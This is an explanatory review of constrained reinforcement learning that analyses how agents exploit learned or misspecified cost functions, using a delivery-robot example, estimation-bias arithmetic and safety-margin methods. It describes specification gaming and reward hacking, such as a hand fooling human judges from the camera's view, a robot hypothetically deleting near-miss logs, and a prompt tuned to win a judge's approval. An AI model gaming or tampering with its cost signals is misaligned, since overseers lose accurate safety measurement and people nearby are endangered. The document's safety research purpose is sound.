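# How Constrained AI Agents Exploit Learned or Misspecified Cost Functions

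## Constrained reinforcement learning: intended, measured and estimated cost

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, the cost, which stands for some harm or risk, such as collisions. The agent has to collect as much of the first score, the reward, as it can while keeping the cost at or below a limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making this the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning, and researchers have since used it on simulated robots, video game characters and language models.

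The cost is a proxy for something designers want to happen rarely or never. They write a function, or train a network, to produce a number that should go up when it happens. An agent can keep that number under the limit and still do what the limit is meant to prevent. The number can diverge from the designers' intention at several points, which need different fixes, so the problem should be defined carefully.

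### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city sidewalks and must keep clear of people. At each time step it is in a state $s$ (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action $a$ (steer, brake, speed up). The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 whenever the robot comes within half a meter of a person and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards and costs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a near miss 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as one now. The cost limit $d$ is the highest total cost the designers will accept.

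Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy, and $J_C(\pi)$ for the same sum of costs:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\gamma = 1$ and count over one working shift, so that $J_C$ is the expected number of near misses per shift, and let $d = 2$. The limit applies to an average, so a robot with no near misses on nine shifts and twenty on the tenth satisfies it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that plan with learned predictions, warns against reading a bound on expected cost as a promise about every run. Constraints can instead limit the probability of a bad total or the average of the worst outcomes, but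 a limit on expected cost is the usual form.

Most algorithms don't attack the constrained problem head on. They turn it into a problem with a price:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

This is the Lagrangian form, and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks with costs, explains it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, with no guarantee that the resulting collision rate will be acceptable. The constrained version lets the designer set the acceptable collision rate directly, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

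Training alternates between two updates. In the policy step, the algorithm holds $\lambda$ still and improves the policy on the combined score $r - \lambda c$, using whatever reinforcement learning method it would use anyway. In the multiplier step, it holds the policy still, compares its cost with the limit, and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Say $\eta = 0.1$ and the robot averages 5 near misses a shift. The multiplier rises by 0.3, so each near miss now costs the robot an extra 0.3 parcels. If the average later drops to 1, the multiplier falls by 0.1, and the policy gets some room to hurry again. Violations accumulate in $\lambda$ over the iterations, as *CSPO* (2026) puts it in describing this as the canonical first-order approach to CMDPs. Ideally the process settles where the robot delivers as many parcels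 as it can at about two near misses a shift.

### Three costs and the gap between them

That account used the single symbol $J_C$ for what are really three quantities.

The intended cost is what the designers want counted, whether or not any signal records it. For the robot, this cost covers everyone the robot endangers, including the toddler below the height of its camera and the cyclist who swerves into traffic to avoid it. The measured cost is the signal used in training, which here comes from the half-meter counter running on the robot's depth camera. The estimated cost is the training algorithm's estimate of a policy's total measured cost. It might be an average over a batch of simulated shifts, or the output of a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from a given state and action. An algorithm can use both, the average to adjust the multiplier and the critic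 to improve the policy, and the two estimates can differ.

Designers don't always write the measured cost by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers the case where nobody has defined the constraint explicitly, so the algorithm must learn both the cost function and the limit. The learned constraint should be functionally equivalent to the true, unknown one, but this isn't guaranteed. In this section, a learned cost still counts as a measured cost.

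What the designers care about in the end is the intended cost after deployment. What training acts on is the estimated cost. Write $I$ for total intended cost, $M$ for total measured cost and $\hat{C}$ for estimated cost, with subscripts for the environment. Then for any policy

$$I_{\text{deploy}} - \hat{C} \;=\; (I_{\text{deploy}} - I_{\text{train}}) \;+\; (I_{\text{train}} - M_{\text{train}}) \;+\; (M_{\text{train}} - \hat{C}).$$

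The middle quantities cancel, so the identity is exact and needs no assumption beyond a common scale for the three costs. Here it is with invented numbers for the trained robot:

| Quantity, in near misses per shift | Value | Excess over the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cost after deployment | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Intended cost in the training environment | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Measured cost in the training environment | 2.6 | 0.8 |
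| Estimated cost | 1.8 | |

The estimate of 1.8 is below the limit of 2, so the algorithm does not raise the multiplier. On real sidewalks, however, the robot has 6 near misses, three times the limit. The estimate is 4.2 too low because real sidewalks are busier than simulated ones (1.5), the counter does not register near misses with children and swerving cyclists (1.9), and the critic underestimates the count (0.8).

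This split matters because fixing one part of the gap doesn't fix the others. A perfect critic would show that the robot exceeds even the measured limit, and training would then lower the measured cost from 2.6 to 2, but the counter would still miss the children. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. They call it a specification error when the cost omits a hazard, and cost underestimation when the cost includes the hazard but the prediction is too low. They argue that merging the two leads people to blame a prediction model for a missing safety objective, or to credit a complete objective for predictions that were wrong. They treat mismatch between the model and the physical world as a separate category.

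The differences in the identity have signs, so they can cancel. If the critic's estimate is 1.9 too high and the counter misses 1.9, the errors cancel exactly, and the robot looks well calibrated until someone fixes the critic. The total is fixed, but the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a camera fails only in real rain. Going through the intended cost in training, as above, attributes the resulting error to the change of environment, while going through the measured cost in deployment attributes it to the measurement. Both breakdowns are valid, but two teams that compare theirs should check that they used the same order.

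The three differences also vary greatly in how hard they are to observe. The third takes only computing time, because it can be observed by running the policy for many episodes and comparing the measured cost with the critic's estimate. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) does this in Safety Gym, using 1,000 episodes as the reference. The second requires a judge of harm who doesn't rely on the measured cost, such as a person watching the footage, and that judge can also be wrong. The first requires deployment, or something close to it.

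### What counts as exploitation

Nearly every cost function is wrong somewhere. For a constrained agent the question is whether training steers toward the places where it is wrong.

Let $e(\pi)$ be the error in the cost for a given policy, meaning either the full gap $I_{\text{deploy}} - \hat{C}$ or any one of its three parts. A positive error makes the policy look safer than it is. Exploitation, which need not be intentional, means here that $e(\pi)$ is positive for policies optimized against the cost and larger for them than for policies that were not.

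Suppose a second robot copies the routes and speeds of human-operated carts. The algorithm estimates its cost at 2.9, but its cost on the street is 3.4, an error of 0.5. The trained robot's error was 4.2, so 0.5 of that is the ordinary inaccuracy of the estimate and the other 3.7 came with optimization. The trained robot causes nearly twice as many near misses as the second robot, even though its estimated cost is lower (1.8 against 2.9).

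Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same subtraction for rewards. Wahi defines the proxy gap $g(\pi)$ as the score a policy gets minus the score it deserves, and proposes reporting $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is a base policy, to distinguish initial miscalibration from what optimization amplified. It follows that a constant error is harmless, because a score that is too high by the same amount for everything still ranks everything correctly.

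That corollary doesn't hold for costs. A counter that misses one near miss per shift for every policy also preserves the ranking, but the limit is an absolute number, so a limit of 2 effectively becomes 3. The constraint then fails without any exploitation. This case is benign because anyone who measures the offset on any policy can correct for it by lowering $d$ by one. That correction doesn't work under exploitation, because the error varies by policy. An engineer who calibrated the cost on the cart-copying robot would correct for 0.5 and leave 3.7 uncorrected.

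This definition depends heavily on the comparison policy, and there is no standard choice of one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses a base policy to define reward hacking, the better-known failure in which a policy scores well on the written reward but badly on the one the designers intended. The definition requires the written reward to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimization leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulator, the written reward was average vehicle speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left cars on the ramps standing still, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

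Exploitation as defined above is a weaker condition, since the outcome need not be worse than the base policy's. The weaker condition is useful because a measurement can become misleading while the outcome stays the same. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting vocabulary the judge tended to approve, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. When there is a cost limit, a measurement that no longer tracks the outcome is already a problem.

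Estimation noise is the most common effect that can be mistaken for exploitation. An average cost over fifty shifts will miss the true value, but the average over another fifty will miss by a different amount, and about half the time in the other direction. Noise becomes exploitation only once training has favored policies because their cost estimates happened to be low.

A run that hasn't yet met its limit is also easy to misread. Its cost is high, but so is the estimate, and the multiplier is still climbing, so more training usually fixes it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example that looks similar but that more training can't fix. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit is zero. The algorithm improves its policy inside a learned model of the world, and because the unsafe event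 never appeared in the model's data, the model predicts cost 0 for both actions. The multiplier update uses the real cost, so $\lambda$ rises by the same step every round. But the policy update compares $1 - \lambda \cdot 0$ for the unsafe action with $0 - \lambda \cdot 0$ for the safe one, so the unsafe action scores higher at every value of $\lambda$. With a correct model, it would score lower as soon as $\lambda$ passed 1. The cost error is 1 on the action that optimization selects and 0 on the other, so this is a clear case of exploitation, and further training against the same model won't end it.

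A multiplier that never stops rising can also mean that no policy meets the limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately caused this by requiring that a game character never touch the ground. The multiplier grew without end and eventually ruined the training run. Identifying why a multiplier keeps rising therefore requires comparing predicted with real cost on the actions the policy takes.

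An agent can also tamper with the signal itself. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes tampering from gaming in the narrower sense, in which behavior satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the point. In its example of gaming, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block upside down, which earned the reward as written. An agent that overwrites the reward on the computer where it runs is tampering. So is a delivery robot that deletes entries from the near-miss log, whereas one that speeds past people its camera can't detect is exploiting the cost without changing the signal.

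A robot might point its camera away from the crowd. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object and so appeared to human judges to be grasping it. They treat this as a flaw in the learned reward. It seems sensible to treat the robot's case the same way, since the counter still computes what its designers wrote, but from worse pictures.

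### Whether constraints curb reward hacking

Proponents of constraints claim, among other things, that they make the designer's job easier, and the evidence for this is good. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't work out before training which penalty weight will produce a desired level of safety. Roy and colleagues, at the game studio Ubisoft, tried to find suitable weights for a character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tested seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale. With two of the requirements in force, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and also did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

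They instead made each cost a yes-or-no indicator, so that the designer can state the limit as a frequency, and used multipliers to find the weights. This worked for each requirement alone. With five at once, the character obeyed them all but never reached the goal until the researchers added a constraint that it do so in 99% of episodes.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for deep learning generally. They prove that in some problems no fixed penalty weight makes the constrained solution optimal. In one of their tests, a classifier's average predicted probability for a class had to reach 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried met the target, though they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. With a multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes met it. They limit their advice to non-negotiable requirements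 and accept that a penalty may suit a proxy quantity with no clear threshold. Quite a few measured costs are proxies of this kind.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that constraints mitigate reward hacking, because training penalizes or rules out any attempt to gain reward by violating the safety constraints. Its experiment uses a five-by-five grid with a danger zone, and the agent learns the cost from examples of good and bad paths. This agent averaged 0.83 violations, against 1.76 for an agent with no cost and 1.10 for one with a hand-written cost. Results varied widely across ten trials (a spread of 0.48 and 0.60 for the two agents with a cost), so the difference between those two is weak evidence that learning the cost helped. A version of the learned-cost agent built on DistilBERT,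 a small language model, had no violations, but it reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes, and it may have avoided the danger zone only because it seldom reached the goal. The standard deviation of its success rate was 40 points, exactly what two trials that always succeeded and eight that never did would give. With the hand-written cost, the same language model succeeded 90% of the time and averaged 0.08 violations.

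The grid agent was also trained with a fixed weight of 0.5 on the cost, so the result supports adding a penalty but provides little evidence about constraints. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also fixes its multiplier, but it derives a guaranteed bound on the true objective from a hard cap on the cost signal. That bound depends on an identity specific to the problem. The environment was also designed with a gap between the written and true objectives, and a cost can cover such a gap when the designer knows exactly what the reward leaves out.

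The designer usually doesn't know how to specify the intended cost exactly, so the cost function is another proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from the reward to the constraints and weights. Roy and colleagues concede that arbitrary cost functions can again lead to unforeseen behavior, and Chua and colleagues concede that learned constraints may not capture everything that safety involves. The multiplier $\lambda$ appears in none of the three differences in the decomposition, so even an ideal Lagrangian method, which finds the best weight for the cost it is given, can't correct an error in that cost, such as a counter that misses toddlers.

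Ray and colleagues anticipated the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying human intentions elsewhere. They answer that designers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a list of prohibitions should be easier to learn and reuse than a full account of the task. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. A narrow prohibition probably is easier to get right than a full task description, but they offer this as a conjecture, and their benchmark can't test it. Safety Gym and Roy and colleagues' experiments each use one cost signal for both training and evaluation, so the measured cost is the intended cost by construction.

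## Why optimization favors underestimated costs, and what safety margins can do

Even if the measured cost captures everything the designers care about, errors in estimating it can make a constrained agent exceed its limit. These errors are more harmful here than in most prediction problems because the best policy usually uses the whole limit, which leaves no room for error, and a search over many policies tends to select one whose cost the algorithm has underestimated.

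### Why the best policy sits on the limit

Suppose the delivery robot's policy averages 1.5 near misses per shift, under its limit of 2. A faster policy delivers more parcels but averages 5 near misses. If the robot runs the faster policy on a random one in seven of its shifts, it averages exactly 2 near misses and delivers more parcels than before, so the first policy wasn't the best one. The same argument applies to any policy below the limit, as long as some riskier policy earns more reward. The exception is a task where the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit, so the constraint has no effect.

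Optimization theory calls this complementary slackness. At the solution,

$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0,$$

so either the Lagrange multiplier is zero or the cost equals the limit. When reward and safety conflict, the multiplier is positive, and the cost equals the limit.

The training algorithm doesn't know $J_C$, so at best it brings its estimate $\hat{C}$ to the limit $d$. When $\hat{C} = d$, the measured cost is $M = d + (M - \hat{C})$, so each unit of underestimation becomes a unit of violation. A policy that used only half its limit could stay within it despite some underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* identifies underestimated cost values as a key cause of violations during training.

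Trained policies do end up close to their limits. *CSPO* reports final costs for nine simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had final costs between 22.0 and 26.8 on eight tasks and 30.5 on the ninth. Four of the nine results were above the limit. Some algorithms stop well short of the limit. EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, had final costs between 10.9 and 19.2 on the five locomotion tasks. The best policy saturates the limit, but an algorithm that doesn't find the best policy may leave slack by accident.

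### Selection among noisy estimates

A natural way to choose a policy is to estimate every candidate's cost and pick the most rewarding one that appears to meet the limit. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this favors estimates that understate the true risk. The effect is called the "optimizer's curse", a term *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006, and "post-decision surprise", which *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to Harrison and March in 1984. That literature mostly deals with overestimated benefits, but an underestimated cost is the same error with the sign reversed.

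Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every candidate policy has a true cost of 30, meaning its average over unlimited episodes. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 5. A candidate passes if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens 16% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.841^{10}$, or 82%.

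The estimation errors average zero across all candidates, but the candidates that pass have an average estimate of 22.4, which is 7.6 too low. The algorithm therefore selects a policy that appears comfortably within the limit but actually exceeds it by 5.

A safety margin, such as enforcing a limit of 20 to stay under 25, cuts the chance of a false pass among ten candidates to 21%, but with 100 candidates the chance is back at 90%.

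| Candidates | At least one passes at a limit of 25 | At least one passes at a limit of 20 | Limit needed to hold the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 21.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 17.2 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10.6 |

So a margin that suits a small search is too small for a large one. Each tenfold increase in candidates requires a smaller addition to the margin than the previous one did, but by 1,000 candidates the enforced limit has still dropped by more than half.

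The example assumes that no candidate is safe, so every pass is a mistake. Suppose instead that five of ten candidates have a true cost of 20, the other five have a true cost of 30, and the riskier five earn more reward. At a limit of 25, each safe candidate passes 84% of the time, but the algorithm chooses a risky one if any pass, which happens 58% of the time. Lowering the limit to 20 reduces that to 11%, but each safe candidate then fails half the time because its true cost is exactly 20.

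Independence is the least realistic assumption. A single cost critic usually estimates the cost of every candidate, and successive policies in a training run resemble each other, so the errors are correlated. If the correlation is one half, the chance that at least one of ten candidates passes at 25 drops from 82% to 54%. If all the candidates share the same error, the chance is 16% however many candidates there are, because they all pass or fail together.

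Correlation between errors thus weakens the effect of a large search, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch. If errors are independent, a fresh batch of episodes will usually catch a candidate that passed by luck, because its new estimate centers on 30 and fails the check 84% of the time. Re-running the critic doesn't help if the error is in the critic itself, because it will produce the same estimate again.

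A shared bias is worse. Suppose the critic's estimates average 22, which is 8 too low. A single candidate then passes 73% of the time, even without any search. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the spread but not the bias, so the chance of a false pass rises toward 100%.

### Fixed margins

A fixed margin replaces the limit $d$ with $d - m$. It gives a guarantee when the underestimate is never larger than $m$:

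$$\hat{C} \le d - m \;\text{ and }\; M - \hat{C} \le m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \le d.$$

The second condition has to hold for the policy that training selects, and not only for those that engineers happened to test.

The margin reduces reward, and *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds the loss by mixing the best policy with one that is strictly safe. Suppose the robot's best policy delivers 40 parcels per shift with 2 near misses, which is the limit, and a cautious policy delivers 20 with none. A margin of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5 near misses. The robot can meet that limit by running the cautious policy on a quarter of its shifts, which averages 35 parcels, so the margin reduces deliveries by at most 5 parcels per shift. The loss can be much larger when even the safest policy is close to the limit. If the cautious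 policy had 1.5 near misses, for example, the robot might have to run it on every shift to meet the same margin.

Experiments with tightened limits show that the algorithm matters as much as the margin. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports an early test in Safety Gym. A limit of 0.5 brought the average cost down to 0.5, but with a limit of zero, some violations remained after training had converged. The paper also reports results for limits of −0.1 and −1.0. Costs in these tasks can't be negative, so no policy can meet either limit. These runs therefore measure how an algorithm responds to an unattainable limit, not how much margin an attainable one needs.

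Constrained policy optimization (CPO) came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1.0, with large losses of reward. At each step, CPO searches for the best small policy change predicted to satisfy the limit. If there is none, it only reduces cost, regardless of reward, and an unattainable limit keeps it doing so permanently. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues explain that a negative limit applies about the same relative penalty at every update. In the multiplier rule given earlier, moving $d$ from 0 to −0.1 adds only $0.1\eta$ to each step.

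The results of a more recent comparison are less uniform. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained several algorithms at limits of 15 and 0 in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym. They report the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return over all episodes, with those that had a violation counted as zero. TRPO-Lagrangian is another multiplier method, built on trust region policy optimization.

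| Algorithm and task | Violation-free episodes, limit 15 | Violation-free episodes, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Car Circle | 54% | 99% | 8.3 | 0.96 |
| CPO, Point Goal | 69% | 86% | 0.29 | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Car Circle | 44% | 81% | 6.8 | 11 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal | 82% | 79% | −0.18 | 0.09 |

CPO again became safer but lost most of its reward. TRPO-Lagrangian barely changed on Point Goal. On Car Circle it became both safer and more rewarding, although its safety varied widely across the five training runs (a standard deviation of 26 points). He et al. concluded that tuning the limit can't help Lagrangian methods. That seems too strong as a general claim, though it may hold for the limits below zero that they tested. Wagner et al. add that under a zero limit the multiplier can only rise, so the outcome depends heavily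 on its starting value. A small value permits unsafe behavior, and a large one can make the policy too cautious for the rest of training.

Even with a cost limit of zero, agents still committed violations on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, and on the two Goal tasks, none completed more than 89% of episodes without a violation. The algorithm with the best safety record on these tasks had a negative safe reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute some of the remaining violations to noisy gradient estimates and to sparse costs, which give an agent no warning until it touches a hazard.

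Tairan He and colleagues drew a similar lesson and changed the cost instead of the limit. When they penalized every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest obstacle, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, though CPO again lost reward. They then developed AutoCost, a method that searches for a better cost automatically. It adds the output of a 41-parameter network to the original cost, trains agents on 50 versions of the network at a time, and keeps the versions whose agents violate the original constraint least. Picking the best of 50 can produce the same selection effect as before, but the researchers also tested the chosen cost on other tasks, robots and obstacles, where agents trained with it had zero violations and rewards comparable to the baselines'. In these tasks, making the cost signal more informative worked better than setting a stricter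 limit on a poor one.

### Margins scaled to uncertainty

A fixed margin wastes reward where the estimate is good and protects too little where it is bad. The alternative is to set the margin by how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the total cost of an episode always lies between 0 and $B$, and an algorithm averages it over $t$ episodes. A bound in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, the average is within

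$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4nT/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the true value for all $n$ constraints and at all $T$ points where the algorithm checks it. Four times as many episodes halve this margin. The number of checks appears only inside the logarithm, so with one constraint and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 10 checks to 1,000 widens the margin by about 30%. The same calculation works for $T$ different policies with $t$ episodes each, provided the policies were fixed before the data came in. Training breaks that condition when it uses the same episodes to improve a policy and to judge it.

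Other algorithms shrink the margin as training proceeds. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost in its learned model, and the resulting upper bound on the cost tightens as data accumulate. Ensembles of cost critics serve a similar purpose, using the disagreement between critics to measure uncertainty. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, shrinks its margin roughly in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, where $t$ now counts training episodes, so halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes. They prove that its total violations over training stay nearly constant as training gets longer, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones.

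The safety margin in FlexDOME's proof was too large to be practical. The experiments, on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, multiplied it by $10^{-5}$ to get reasonable learning speed. FlexDOME kept violations near zero in these tests, while two competing methods oscillated and accumulated violations, but the proof doesn't cover a margin that small. Without the terms that stabilize the policy and multiplier updates, FlexDOME oscillated severely despite the margin. A margin sized for estimation error may be too small to absorb swings in the cost itself.

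Prinster and colleagues set the margin by how far a new policy departs from one known to be safe. They have records of the safe policy's actions and whether each one violated the constraint. To estimate the new policy's risk, they give more weight to actions it would take more often than the safe policy did. They then add an allowance for one unseen action, assuming the worst possible outcome. With 99 equally weighted records and 9 violations, the estimate is (9 + 1)/100, or 10%. If the new policy differs so much that a single unseen action could carry 20% of the weight, the allowance alone is 20 percentage points.

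The procedure starts from the safe policy, moves in small steps toward the optimized one, and stops at the first step that fails. Because it never considers bolder policies beyond that point, it can't choose one on the basis of a lucky estimate. In a test that imitates biomolecule design, infeasible designs rose to more than 80% of samples without this control, while with it the rate stayed near the chosen tolerance. The guarantee holds on average, not in every case, and it requires a safe starting policy and an unchanging mix of situations. It also allows a small excess over the tolerance when the procedure is sensitive to single records.

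A held-out test is another way to deal with selection. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained language models with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, both learned from human comparisons. During training, they require that

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau,$$

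where $\tau$ is the limit. The factor $K$ shrinks with sample size, and they inflate it because training compares many candidate models on the same data. The finished model must then pass a statistical test on prompts that played no part in training, or the algorithm returns no model at all.

They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and observed no failures in 30 trials. This result is consistent with the 10% limit but only barely supports it, since a true failure rate of 9.5% would produce no failures in 30 trials about one time in twenty. In a separate comparison with one training run per setting, their method met all five limits they tried, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin or the test, missed the two strictest.

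The final test scores responses with the same cost model used in training, so it catches sampling error, including the error from selecting estimates that are low by chance, but not harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Chittepu and colleagues also had a separate judge, GPT-4, compare responses to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated their model's response as more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This is modest evidence that the gain wasn't limited to the cost model's scores.

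### When a margin cannot help

All these margins depend on the estimate containing some information about the danger. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for a method that tightens its threshold when conditions change quickly. It proves that tightening doesn't raise risk if the cost estimator ranks actions consistently with their real risk, up to a bounded error.

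A model can have good test accuracy and still produce false gains when decisions are optimized against it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment policy could do better than chance. A standard method, which uses the same predictive model to optimize the assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The paper's theoretical examples show that large false gains can persist even when the model is accurate on held-out data, the historical assignments were random, and separate halves of the data are used to choose and evaluate the policy.

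The cause is systematic error from regularization, a technique that prevents overfitting and typically pulls a statistical model's predictions toward zero where data are scarce. The bias is small on the historical data, but optimization moves the policy toward cases where the bias is large. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce models with the same bias. Bastani and colleagues studied benefits, but the mechanism should be at least as troublesome for costs. A cost of zero means safe, so a critic that pulls its predictions toward zero in unfamiliar states makes those states look safe.

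In the extreme case of underestimation, a cost model assigns zero cost to a dangerous region. Lowering the limit from 25 to 20, or even to 1, doesn't keep the policy out of that region, because going there adds nothing to its estimated cost. Scaling the margin to the model's uncertainty helps only if the model is uncertain about that region, and it may be confident in its wrong estimate.

Tightening the limit can even make things worse. Suppose the robot has three routes, with these invented figures per shift:

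| Route | Parcels | Measured near misses | Actual near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Past a school | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| Empty back streets | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The camera misses the small children on the school route. With a limit of 2, the robot always takes the plaza and has 2 actual near misses. If a cautious engineer lowers the limit to 1, the robot does best by splitting its shifts evenly between the plaza and the school route, and it averages 3. At a limit of zero, it always takes the school route and has 4. The robot never chooses the back streets, the only safe route, because their measured cost is no lower than the school route's and it delivers fewer parcels there.

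## Cost critics that estimate future cost too low

Training makes an action more likely when the cost critic predicts little future cost for it. The selection effect that favors policies whose costs are underestimated therefore also applies to single actions, many thousands of times in one training run. The damage can be greater for actions because the critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an underestimate for one state lowers its estimates for earlier states.

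### How noise becomes bias

Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning. Instead of waiting for an episode to end, the algorithm moves each prediction $\hat Q(s,a)$ toward a target made of the cost it has just observed and the critic's prediction for the next state $s'$ and action $a'$:

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

Suppose each prediction equals the true future cost $Q(s,a)$ plus an error $\epsilon_a$ that averages zero. If the policy takes the action with the lowest prediction, the errors no longer average out:

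$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a (Q(s,a) + \epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The lowest predicted cost is never higher than the prediction for the action with the lowest true cost. That prediction is right on average, so the lowest predicted cost can't, on average, exceed the lowest true cost. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described the opposite error for rewards, where taking a maximum makes estimates too high. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, ICML 2025) applied the argument to costs.

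Suppose the delivery robot meets a crowd at five street crossings per shift and can pass each crowd on the left or the right. Either side leads to 0.5 near misses on average, so the true average total is 2.5, above the limit of 2. The critic's prediction for each side is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. At the last crossing, both predictions are 0.8 a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one is 0.2. The robot takes the side with the lower prediction, which averages 0.35.

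The target for the previous crossing then includes that value. Without discounting, this target is 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 instead of 1.0, and choosing between two noisy predictions lowers the estimate by another 0.15, to 0.70. Repeating this back to the first crossing gives a predicted total of 1.75 for the shift, which is under the limit, although the robot still averages 2.5 near misses.

For a robot that always keeps left, an equally noisy critic would predict 2.5 on average, because the critic's errors don't affect where that robot goes. This underestimation is therefore exploitation as defined earlier. If one side is worse, noise can also make the robot choose it. With true costs of 0.5 and 0.7 at the last crossing, the robot takes the worse side a quarter of the time, and the critic's prediction for that side is 0.4 each time.

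Each update to a neural-network policy shifts its actions slightly toward lower predicted cost, without comparing every action. Gao and colleagues adapt a result from TD3, a reward-learning algorithm, to argue that small enough updates of this kind also lead the critic to underestimate future cost.

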